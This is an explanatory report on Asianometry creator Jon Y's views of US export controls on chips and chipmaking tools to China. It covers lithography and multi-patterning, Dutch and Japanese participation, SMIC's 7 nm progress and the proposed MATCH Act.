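# Jon Y (Asianometry) on US chip export controls against China and whether they work

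## Who is Jon Y, and what did the United States restrict?

Jon Y makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel, newsletter and podcast on technology, business and Asian history, best known for its videos on the computer chip industry. The US chip export controls, introduced in October 2022, require companies to get a licence before sending China advanced chips, the machines that make them, or the related software and know-how. The government often refuses the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Jon Y doubts that the controls can stop China's chip industry, but he has said much less about whether they slow Chinese AI.

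### The channel and the interviews

Jon Y's channel, Asianometry, had more than 768,000 subscribers when it joined the subscription bundle of the technology newsletter Stratechery around January 2025. By then he had made 31 videos about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. He also had a 30-video semiconductor course, which covers topics from chip design to the machines of ASML, a Dutch toolmaker.

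His views on the industry are on record in six interviews:

- 17 February 2022: Manifold, the podcast of Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. *ManifoldOne Podcast Episode#4* (2022) gives the date, almost eight months before the controls.
- 8 December 2022: Jordan Schneider (2022), in *ChinaTalk*, a podcast on China and technology, asked Jon Y and Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, how they had learned the subject. Jon Y did not comment on the controls, then two months old.
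- Early August 2023: Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, mostly about the hardware behind AI.
- 18 October 2023: Schneider (2023), in *ChinaTalk*, brought back both men, with Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, to react to new rules from BIS. Pagoda Capital News (2023), in *New Export Controls!*, posted a transcript two days later.
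- October 2024: Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast popular with AI researchers, interviewed Jon Y and Dylan Patel together. Jon Y's most direct remarks on the controls come from this conversation.
- 20 January 2025: Ben Thompson, in *ASML*, his page of Stratechery pieces on that company, lists an interview with Jon Y about YouTube, chipmaking, Intel and TSMC.

This account of Jon Y's views on the October 2022 and October 2023 rules is based on interviews, because a search by title found no readable Asianometry video or newsletter post explaining either set.

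Jon Y came to the subject from investment research. He told Hsu that stock valuations bored him but that he liked initiation reports, the long company histories that banks write when they start to cover a firm. His videos do something similar in about twenty minutes. In ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, he said he starts with an article or blog post, then reads scientific papers and then textbooks, until the same terms recur and begin to make sense. For one video on superconductors, he read about 30 papers and three textbooks.

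That method works well for history and engineering, but less well for finding out what Chinese factories have achieved recently. Jon Y called mainland coverage of the industry "pretty iffy", and he told Hsu that you have to talk to someone inside to know the real state of things there, since he presumed that Beijing treats much of it as a state secret. He therefore bases his judgements about China mostly on economics and on the history of other countries that tried to catch up.

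AI podcasts invite him to talk about hardware. In August 2023, when Silicon Valley was complaining of a shortage of AI chips (processors suited to the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models), he told the podcast Hear This Idea that the shortage was mostly a planning problem. He said that these chips brought in about 7% of TSMC's revenue, compared with about 20% from Apple, and that TSMC therefore had plenty of room to make more once customers gave it notice. He claims no expertise in AI itself. When the hosts remarked that he had thought much less than some of their other guests about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a person can do, he said he spends no time on it.

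### How a chip gets made

Companies such as Nvidia and Apple design chips and send the designs to a chip factory, or fab. Jon Y compares the fab to a restaurant that cooks the customer's recipe. In the version he gave Hsu, toolmakers such as ASML sell the ovens, TSMC, Samsung and Intel do the cooking, and a restaurant that wastes too much dough on each loaf goes out of business.

A fab has to find the right temperature, pressure and mix of chemicals, known as a recipe, for every machine in the line. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that each TSMC recipe comes out of many years of experiments and is highly secret. A rival that buys the same machines still has to develop its own recipes.

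Fabs build up circuits layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a chip. Lithography projects a layer's pattern onto the wafer by shining light through a template called a mask. Jon Y likens it to a printing press. Etching machines then cut the pattern into the material, and other machines deposit new films or implant charged atoms. By his count, each mask layer takes 15 to 20 steps and a "3 nm" generation chip has around 80 such layers, for a total of well over a thousand steps.

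Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each of *n* steps leaves a fraction *p* of the chips working, and failures are independent, the yield is *p* to the power *n*. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that a thousand steps at 98 or 99% each would leave a yield of 40%. His point was that a factory can know every step and still produce mostly scrap, but he understated it. At 99% per step, only about four chips in 100,000 would survive. A 40% yield would require about 99.91% per step.

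Finer patterns need shorter-wavelength light. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which Jon Y calls "low-power X-rays". As Hsu explained on Manifold, an EUV machine heats tin droplets into plasma with a laser, then steers the plasma's light with extremely precise mirrors. One machine costs $100 million to $200 million. Only ASML sells working EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China's chipmakers for production. Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with it in DUV.

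EUV took some twenty years to arrive. Physicists knew the light could print a chip, but according to Jon Y, the source was for years too dim for a fab to earn more with EUV than with DUV. DUV can also print finer features than its wavelength suggests, because a fab can print one layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Hsu and Jon Y agreed in February 2022 that "7 nm" chips were possible without EUV, though not at a competitive cost.

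Those nanometre figures name a process node, a generation of chipmaking technology. They once referred to real distances on the chip, but Jon Y says the number is now "a marketing term." According to him, the figures stopped matching those distances when the industry turned its transistors (the switches that make up a circuit) on their side, in a design called FinFET. That improved the transistors in a way the old measure did not capture, and manufacturers kept lowering the number.

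Processors are logic chips, which perform calculations. Memory chips store data, and two types matter for the US rules. DRAM holds working data as electric charge and loses it without power. NAND flash keeps data with the power off and gains capacity by stacking layers. Packaging, the step after the fab, gives a chip its housing and electrical connections. In an AI chip, it also places the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When asked in 2023 what would hold back AI hardware, Jon Y picked memory because the arithmetic is simple and the hard part is delivering the model's data to the processor fast enough.

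### What he thought before the controls

In 2020, before the Manifold interview, the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the telecoms and phone company whose design arm, HiSilicon, had created the Kirin phone processor. Hsu thought the security case was weak. American officials were worried about Huawei's 5G network equipment, which ran on older chips, but they had wrecked its phone business, which was briefly close to the largest in the world.

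Jon Y thought instead that American officials wanted to remove HiSilicon's design ability before its chips spread to the rest of the world. He noted that Washington had left alone the phone makers Oppo and Vivo, which buy their processors from suppliers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek. Hsu objected that no other phone maker had ever talked of using HiSilicon's Kirin chips, and Jon Y replied that exporting them was the obvious next step. Neither man had documents showing what the officials intended. Jon Y called the ban a chess move, "a pretty nasty one too", and compared it with American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s.

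He recounted that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had tried to buy EUV equipment from ASML to make 7 nm chips economically, but American pressure had blocked the sale. China had its own lithography company, SMEE. As far as he could tell, its machines worked scientifically but failed commercially, and he expected that to continue unless something "horrendous" happened, such as Chinese fabs losing access to foreign DUV machines.

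Jon Y applied the same commercial test to everything, and called an advanced chip that nobody would buy at its true cost a "show pony". Hsu countered that, after what happened to Huawei, a country surely needs to be able to make such chips even at a loss. Jon Y agreed that the strategic case was real, but he still expected China to struggle, with a domestic market too small to support the industry. He expected the government to keep trying until something worked, and warned that two or three years would not be enough to judge the outcome.

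Jon Y left open whether the United States should deny China technology at all, saying, "Luckily I'm not the person who has to decide." He had been reading about the same argument over the Soviet Union. Americans had to choose between selling the Soviets technology, which kept them interested in Western goods, and withholding it, which was a bet that they could not build their own.

### The rules of October 2022

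BIS announced its decision on 7 October 2022, but part of it was already public. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first disclosure to 1 September, when it emerged that Nvidia and AMD could no longer freely sell their best AI chips to China. One half of the October rules covered AI chips and chips bound for Chinese supercomputers, and the other covered chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect wafers. Exporters could apply for a licence, but *US restricts GPU sales to China* quotes a New York Times report that officials meant to deny most applications.

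For tools, the test was what the Chinese factory made. BIS required a licence to supply a fab that produced any of the following:

- logic chips at the 16 or 14 nm node or below, with FinFET or newer transistors
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more
- DRAM at 18 nm or below

The threshold for logic chips was several generations behind TSMC, which was already selling 5 nm chips. The NAND threshold covered chips that China already made, as the memory maker YMTC was producing 128-layer chips and hoped to sell flash to Apple. BIS also restricted people as well as goods. According to TRT World's *Chip wars* (2022), American citizens, green card holders and residents now faced penalties for helping such fabs without a licence, wherever the goods came from.

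A test based on the factory's output has a weakness, because one DUV machine can serve several nodes. A fab can order it for 28 nm work and later use it for a finer node. This worry was no longer just theoretical after SMIC's 7 nm chip appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023.

Officials described the controls' purpose in more than one way. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) gives the stated aim as limiting Chinese firms' ability to make the highest-end chips, including those for AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who in September 2022 called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The choice of aim affects how to judge the controls. A single good Chinese chip counts against a policy meant to prevent high-end manufacturing, but a policy meant to keep a lead can succeed while China improves every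 year, as long as American companies improve faster.

### October 2023 and after

Nvidia soon found a way around the restrictions on chips. BIS had judged chips by both their performance and how fast they exchange data with other chips. In the transcript from Pagoda Capital News, Dylan Patel explains that a designer could reduce one of the two, leave the rest of the chip excellent, and keep selling it. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it made for China.

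In October 2023 BIS closed the gap by adding a test of performance density, or performance per area of silicon, so that nobody could ship small pieces of a large chip for assembly in China. A company with a chip just below the threshold had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. Chinese firms could no longer buy through subsidiaries in places like Singapore, and exporters needed licences for about forty other countries, to make resale harder. Dylan Patel judged the new chip rules close to perfect, apart from modest smuggling. O'Laughlin called them "draconian". They were talking right after the rules came out, and Schneider warned listeners that the discussion was half-baked.

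BIS also added more chipmaking tools to the list and began requiring licences for some resales of tools. The Netherlands and Japan, home to other major toolmakers, introduced their own rules that year. Schneider pointed out that BIS still allowed foreign companies to service machines already in China and Chinese firms to rent AI chips from American cloud providers.

Most of the analysis in that episode came from Dylan Patel and O'Laughlin. Jon Y's contributions were short and mainly about the toolmakers. Patel said Jon Y had asked why the rules gave equipment companies preferential treatment. When O'Laughlin cited the large share of ASML's sales going to China, Jon Y asked how much of it went to Taiwanese companies with fabs there, and O'Laughlin said nobody had that breakdown. The question was fair, since TSMC has a factory in Nanjing. Jon Y had little sympathy for ASML's complaints about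 lost DUV revenue and suggested that it improve its EUV machines instead.

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM. The same package changed the Entity List, which names companies that need special licences to buy American goods, and the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. ChinaTalk also covered these changes. In January 2025 a further rule set which countries could build large AI data centres, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Paul Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that a policy aimed at a few critical technologies has spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries.

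## Why did controls on chipmaking tools need the Netherlands and Japan?

American companies lead in deposition, etching and inspection machines, but none sells the lithography machines that a modern fab needs. Those come from the Netherlands and Japan, and Japan also supplies most of the chemicals used with them.

### Who makes what

Jon Y went through this supply chain on Hear This Idea in August 2023. When a host said that ASML had more or less monopolised lithography, he raised a finger to object that this was true only of EUV. Besides Canon's and Nikon's DUV machines, he said, Japan supplies:

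- much of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that goes on a wafer before exposure
- many of the masks, and the blank plates that become masks
- most of the machines that write a circuit onto a mask, a business with two or three companies worldwide, one of them in Austria

He said this concentration developed over the past 20 to 30 years, as the biggest chipmakers cut the number of suppliers they used. Each niche ended up with one leader, "maybe an A-minus supplier", and a few much weaker firms.

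*The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023 by Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, argues that Japan could shut down any country's chipmaking by withholding photoresist. A handful of Japanese companies make the vast majority of it, with the American firm DuPont a distant fourth, and the machines that apply, bake and develop it are all Japanese.

A US-only ban leaves gaps even where American companies lead. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the big American toolmakers, complained that under the October 2022 rules they would lose their Chinese customers to Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands.

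### His caution about "choke points"

The hosts asked whether China had choke points of its own. Jon Y named rare earths, then other refined minerals such as lithium, which China processes because the work is dirty and often unprofitable elsewhere. He was wary of the term, though. He considered these choke points in the broadest sense, because someone can disrupt the supply, but the minerals became so cheap only because of subsidies, and other countries used to refine them and perhaps could again. He added that "you can also argue the same thing about chips". As he saw it, both governments were putting up gates they could close when the time came.

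The comparison works better for old tools than for new ones. Nikon sold the first DUV machine in 1988, so that technology has had decades to spread. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide to the rules from the think tank IAPS, ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years making EUV commercial. A country that reopens a refinery is returning to something it once knew how to do, but China has never had a working EUV industry.

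### How the allies joined

The United States started with the Netherlands, where the Trump administration persuaded the government in 2019 to block EUV sales to China. The usual forum for wider controls was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that agree on lists of sensitive goods. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan.

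The US, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unwritten agreement in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool that July, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September and covered some deposition tools, as well as ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines. Immersion machines are the most advanced kind of DUV machine and put water between the lens and the wafer.

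SemiAnalysis had already argued that a ban on immersion machines alone would not be enough. Its case rests on the Rayleigh criterion, which gives the smallest feature a single exposure can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens collects. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so its limit is a feature about 36 nm wide, or lines that repeat every 72 nm. The finest metal lines in TSMC's 7 nm process repeat every 40 nm.

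Multi-patterning lets a fab make lines closer together than its machine can print them. In the version SemiAnalysis considered, the fab prints lines at four times the spacing it wants, then uses deposition and etching to turn each line into four. For a 40 nm spacing, it prints lines 160 nm apart, with features 80 nm wide. An older "dry" DUV machine, with an NA of 0.93, can do that at a k₁ of 0.385, well above the limit. By the same calculation, an immersion machine can reach the 28 nm spacing of TSMC's 5 nm process at a k₁ of 0.391. Even the previous generation of DUV, with a wavelength of 248 nm, can reach the spacing of a 14 nm chip.

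These methods cost more, but SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling the cost of lithography on a 14 nm process would raise the cost of a wafer by only about 19%. But the argument relies on a formula that covers only resolution. A fab also has to align each layer with the one below, which older machines do less accurately. The formula can be used to show that dry machines could print the lines, but not to estimate how many of the chips would work.

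### The dispute over the 1980i

ASML's 1980i, an immersion machine, fell just outside the 2023 Dutch rule. In the Pagoda Capital News transcript of an October 2023 ChinaTalk episode, Dylan Patel says it is basically the tool TSMC used for 7 nm. SMIC had been free to import it for the previous year. Patel calls this "a humongous loophole" because the US rules were supposed to hold China at 14 nm.

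Washington's ability to close this gap alone depended on how much American technology the machine contained. ASML said it used "limited US technology" and could ship everything except EUV machines from the Netherlands. SemiAnalysis replied that Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, engineers the light source, and that the software for correcting masks is also American. US law normally covers foreign goods with American parts only if those parts exceed a certain share of the goods' value. In October 2023, BIS reduced that share to zero for machines of the 1980i's class going to advanced Chinese fabs.

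O'Laughlin read the new rule as covering the 1980i and said ASML was trying its "absolute hardest" to get around the controls. He noted that China accounted for 46% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2023, compared with 24% for Taiwan, and suspected that Chinese buyers were stocking up before the rules changed. ASML first said the 1980i was unrestricted, then told investors it expected to lose at least 10% of its Chinese sales. According to Dylan Patel, ASML was stopping shipments only to certain advanced fabs, and did not count SMIC or the memory maker CXMT among them.

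The 46% is an upper limit on what Chinese companies bought, because sales to China include machines for foreign-owned fabs there. Jon Y asks about Taiwanese-owned fabs, such as TSMC's plant, but Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory fabs in China.

Jon Y joked that ASML should improve its EUV machines and perhaps ship high-NA, a newer model with a larger numerical aperture. O'Laughlin replied that, from a capitalist's point of view, there is no reason to make a new product if you can sell the old one for more.

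In September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the 1980i and the older 1970i, which settled who licenses the 1980i. That December, BIS claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made tools but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. The bargain let allies with similar controls run those controls themselves. Toolmakers in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia got no exemption.

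IAPS reports that some older but capable immersion machines may still go to China despite the controls, and that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get them.

### What the toolmakers want

In October 2024 Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that he thought an official deciding which lithography machines to restrict would have to ask ASML, because ASML knows which machine can do what. Jon Y added that the company would be thinking, "What's going to cost us the most money?"

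He was reasoning from incentives and did not claim to know of any meeting. ASML read the October 2023 rule in a way that let it keep most of its Chinese customers, which fits his suspicion. But officials can hardly avoid asking the company, since few people outside it know the machines as well.

Dylan Patel then gave the toolmakers' standard reply, that restrictions will lead China to build its own industry, and partly agreed with it. He compared US policy to removing pieces from a jigsaw puzzle one at a time, each time showing China which piece to make next. He thought the US should either ban nearly everything at once or leave the industry alone.

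### The MATCH Act

Congress is now considering something closer to a full ban. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, which would end the bargain of December 2024. The bill would also cover more DUV machines. Restrictions on servicing matter because these machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

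The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded to the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales, by telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He said the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China. Dutch MPs warned that it could damage the lead Washington wants to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). If the bill passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by China's state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

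In June, the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, partly in the hope of avoiding further restrictions. Japan is also a member. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reported on 7 December that Congress was due to vote later that month and that Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington.

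Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, and JP Morgan has cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. China's share of the company's sales has already fallen:

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% | O'Laughlin, in Pagoda Capital News |
| Recent quarters, as of October 2024 | about 48% | Dylan Patel, to Dwarkesh Patel |
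| 2025 | nearly a third | Stanciuc |
| 2026, ASML's forecast | about 20% | Quell |

China's share fell largely because ASML's sales grew elsewhere. ASML sold a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on demand for AI, and China's 20% of that is about €2.3 billion. In 2023, China's 46% of €5.3 billion in machine sales was about €2.4 billion. By this rough count, ASML earns nearly as much from China as it did when O'Laughlin complained.

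### Do bans create Chinese rivals?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, repeated the toolmakers' warning in October 2026, saying that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The argument is that a Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on a worse domestic machine, so a ban would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they lack. Jon Y distrusts the toolmakers' motives but accepts much of their economic argument, and his 2022 forecast for SMEE, China's own lithography company, rested on the same logic.

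Sales can also create rivals. O'Laughlin said that some of the Applied Materials machines shipped to China end up in labs that take them apart to copy them. Dylan Patel recalled a machine at a trade show that looked exactly like Applied's Endura, a deposition tool, and O'Laughlin identified the maker as Naura, a Chinese company. He saw this as China's usual approach, which is to copy a good product, make it cheaper, then try to improve it, though the resemblance is little evidence of how well the machine performs.

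Progress in lithography has been slower. According to SemiAnalysis, in early 2023 SMEE had shipped working machines that used an older, longer wavelength than DUV, but its 193 nm machine was not ready for production. SemiAnalysis thought SMEE could catch up, partly because companies in ASML's supply chain, such as the German optics maker Zeiss, were expanding in China through joint ventures. IAPS, which considers the controls highly effective, writes that China has so far matched foreign tools only in simpler work such as packaging and testing chips, and relies on stockpiled imports for lithography.

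None of this refutes Dassen. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and still has no replacement, but ASML needed 17 years to develop them. In DUV, Chinese fabs never lost access to foreign machines, so SMEE never got the captive customers that the toolmakers warn about. SMEE would get those customers if the MATCH Act passed and the allies complied.

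## Why does Jon Y say China's chip industry cannot be stopped?

In October 2024 Dwarkesh Patel asked Jon Y whether he agreed with Dylan Patel that the export controls were "kind of a failure". Jon Y didn't accept the word. "Failure is a tough word to say because what are we trying to achieve?" His own view went roughly like this:

- Whether the controls have failed depends on their aim.
- Lithography is not really the "linchpin" of chipmaking. If you keep pulling at that one thread, other technologies develop to make up for it.
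- The Chinese government has long believed that it must be able to make chips, "but now they really believe it."
- Stopping the industry from progressing is therefore "basically impossible".

Jon Y meant that China's progress cannot be stopped, and he has never predicted that China would catch up with TSMC. In Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*, a written interview from about mid-2024, he expected SMIC to struggle to run its nodes economically enough to compete with TSMC, which he said would process over 10 million wafers that year. He would still bet on SMIC against virtually everyone else, "if allowed to". In Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors* (2025), he said that nothing in chipmaking is impossible, since people made it all in the first place, but that making chips economically enough to export is much harder.

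Dylan Patel's complaint about removing jigsaw pieces one at a time is a different argument. He objects to how the United States has applied its controls, and he thinks there is "immense capability to restrict China" in wafer fabrication if Washington would use it. Jon Y's argument implies that a better policy could achieve less. If Beijing's determination and substitute techniques keep the industry moving, a broader ban would slow it but not stop it.

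Dylan Patel credits much of China's determination to the sanctions, while Jon Y says the belief was already there. The Taipei Times (2023) reports that SMIC received land and tax exemptions when it started more than two decades ago, which supports Jon Y's view.

### How multi-patterning makes up for EUV

Multi-patterning, which lets a fab make 7 nm chips with DUV machines, is the clearest example of a substitute technique, though Jon Y did not name any in that answer.

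The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints every other line and etches those lines into the wafer, then recoats it and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The two exposures have to line up almost perfectly, because a line that lands too close to its neighbour can short the circuit.

Self-aligned patterning avoids that problem by printing only once:

1. The fab prints widely spaced ridges and coats them with a thin film.
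2. It etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls of each ridge.
3. It removes the ridges, which leaves two thin lines where each ridge stood.
4. For quadruple patterning, it treats those lines as new ridges and does the whole thing again.

Deposition and etching create the fine features here, so the lithography machine only has to print the coarse starting pattern. That fits what Jon Y told Stratechery, that etching is underrated and lithography gets too much attention. He added that even TSMC uses EUV for only a very small percentage of its steps.

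The technique produces long parallel lines, though, so the fab needs more masks to cut them into a circuit, and every pass adds deposition, etching and cleaning. Van Gerven reports in *China lines up multi-patterning to bypass EUV* that Huawei and its partners have filed a patent on quadruple patterning, apparently aimed at 5 nm-class chips. He also notes that Intel had trouble when it tried the technique in volume production at 10 nm. Jon Y is less sure what went wrong. He told Stratechery that Intel has never really explained it, and that the whole specification was too ambitious.

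The exposures themselves may not be the main expense. According to SemiWiki, two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and even four DUV exposures use slightly less energy than one EUV exposure. The effect of the extra steps on yield is a bigger concern.

Jon Y's example of a thousand-step process helps here. With the arithmetic corrected, a 40% yield needs about 99.91% of the chips to survive each step, so small losses matter even more than he suggested. Suppose a fab has reached 40% and multi-patterning adds 100 steps:

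| Change to a 1,000-step process with a 40% yield | New yield |
|---|---|
| 100 more steps, as reliable as the old ones | about 37% |
| 100 more steps at 99.5% each | about 24% |
| No new steps, but half the losses at every step | about 63% |

The middle row is probably closest to what happens at first because, as Jon Y understands it, yield problems come mostly from new steps and from steps that interact badly. The last row shows why low yields may be temporary. The model is crude because real defects cluster and a large chip catches more of them than a small one.

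Nobody outside SMIC has good yield figures. TrendForce relays a report that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 33%. If those figures were right, each working chip would cost about 3.6 times as much as a rival's at an 80% yield. But TrendForce got the numbers third-hand, from a technology site citing unnamed investors, and the process was still in development.

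### What SMIC has built

SMIC's first 7 nm chip was found in a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. According to eeNews Europe, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, estimated that SMIC had taken only two years to go from 14 nm to 7 nm, compared with three for TSMC and five for Samsung. In TechInsights' *SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*, an analyst admitted being one of the many who hadn't believed the process was commercially feasible.

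SMIC's speed is a bit less surprising because TSMC had already made 7 nm chips with DUV, so SMIC knew it could be done. TechInsights found several similarities between the two processes. SMIC also had most of the equipment. SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* pointed out that almost every tool on a 14 nm line also works at 7 nm.

In 2023 Huawei put a SMIC 7 nm processor, the Kirin 9000S, in a phone. SemiAnalysis found it roughly level with Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old.

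The best evidence on what came next is a teardown from Dylan Patel's firm, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). It compares Huawei's Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV. SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on N+3, its third-generation 7 nm process.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
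| Spacing between gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the lowest metal lines | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of those lines | quadruple | double |

A standard cell is the small block of transistors that designers repeat to build a circuit. SMIC's process and TSMC's N6 have the same gate spacing, so SMIC's 5% lead in density matches the difference in cell height. SMIC shortens the cell partly by placing an electrical contact directly over the gate, which TSMC doesn't do on N6. This is a strong example of Jon Y's compensation argument, because part of the gain comes from layout and has little to do with the lithography machine.

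Despite its density, the Kirin 9030 Pro performs only about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier, and it is further behind on efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Apple's better core design, and the rest from a newer TSMC process.

SMIC can probably go further. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but more layers would need quadruple patterning, and they expect it to take longer and cost more than the last step. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, and aims for 295 million transistors per mm² by 2031. That figure counts every layer in the stack, and by the same count an AMD chip due in 2026 reaches 460 million.

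Burn-Jeng Lin, who led the industry's move to immersion lithography while at TSMC, has a similar view to Jon Y's. Chen writes in *Weekly news roundup* that Lin suggests China may avoid competing on smaller nodes by using other methods, materials and architectures.

### Where the compensation argument runs out

So far, SMIC has had to work around only the lack of EUV machines, because it could still use DUV machines from abroad. One supply-chain executive told Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* that domestic lithography tools are "still a blank spot". SMIC is testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce, but it is still a long way from using the machine in production.

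Jon Y seems to see this limit himself. He told Stratechery that cutting Chinese fabs off from foreign toolmakers would be "immensely damaging". He said that even a fairly senior manager in TSMC's lithography bay has no idea how the machine works and relies on others, such as the manufacturer, to explain how to use it. The thought of rebuilding a node around a different machine made him anxious because it would add so much uncertainty.

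Jon Y's claim that stopping China's chip industry is "basically impossible" is still untested against a full ban, because the controls he was judging had large loopholes. Dylan Patel said in the same conversation that Washington had sanctioned one SMIC site, in Shanghai, while the company imported dozens of tools into Beijing, supposedly for 28 nm chips.

The evidence for Dylan Patel's jigsaw theory is also mixed. Design software supports it, since Huawei has shipped several processors using tools developed in China while cut off from the main American suppliers. But the theory fits lithography badly, because Washington took that piece away first, with the EUV ban of 2019, and China still hasn't replaced it.

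### What would count as success?

Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the bad yields at SMIC, if caused by its lack of EUV, meant the controls had succeeded. Dylan Patel replied that SMIC's process was brand new. Jon Y said, "Success means they stop. They're not stopping."

That is a much harder standard to meet than Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, which doesn't require China to stop. By Sullivan's standard, the controls look better than Jon Y suggests. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, in a scornful response to the excitement over N+3, puts SMIC six years behind, compared with four in 2023. Huawei's phone processor has also fallen further behind its rivals, from one to two years in 2023 to about three years now.

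Ahmad and Wagner also conclude that China is not closing the gap. Their firm competes with TechInsights for customers, and the two firms disagree about how impressive N+3 is, so their agreement on the gap makes the conclusion somewhat more credible. Their agreement doesn't prove that the controls widened the gap, but SMIC did try to buy EUV machines and would presumably be using them by now if it had been able to buy them.

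Washington did fail at the narrower goal of its October 2022 rules, which was to hold China at about 14 nm in logic chips. SMIC was already shipping 7 nm chips when the rules came out, and has since introduced two more generations of that process.

Jon Y's standard is too strict if taken literally, because hardly any sanction on a large and determined country could meet it. The more reasonable idea behind it is that any delay eventually ends. He told Stratechery that he wouldn't be surprised by a gap of three to five years, and that the time would be "gone before you know it". People would then marvel at how fast China had caught up, even though three to five years had been the forecast all along. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how the United States uses it.

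### People and secrets

Jon Y's most relevant Asianometry video is about the engineer Liang Mong Song. In the script, which Business Next has published, he ends by arguing that people matter more in the chip industry than EUV machines. The video appears to predate the controls, since he mentions a retirement in November 2021 and treats SMIC's 7 nm process as still to come.

SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, had spent two decades at Texas Instruments. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that Chang sold a Taiwanese chip company to TSMC, stayed for eight or nine months, then left for Shanghai, partly because he wanted to bring religion to China. A "conga line" of Taiwanese engineers followed him. TSMC sued SMIC for patent infringement and won. According to the South China Morning Post, Chang stepped down in November 2009, three days after SMIC settled a long-running lawsuit. SMIC then stayed on older nodes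 for years, according to the video. This is a counterexample to the idea that nothing holds these companies back, although SMIC was held back by a lawsuit rather than export controls, and only for a while.

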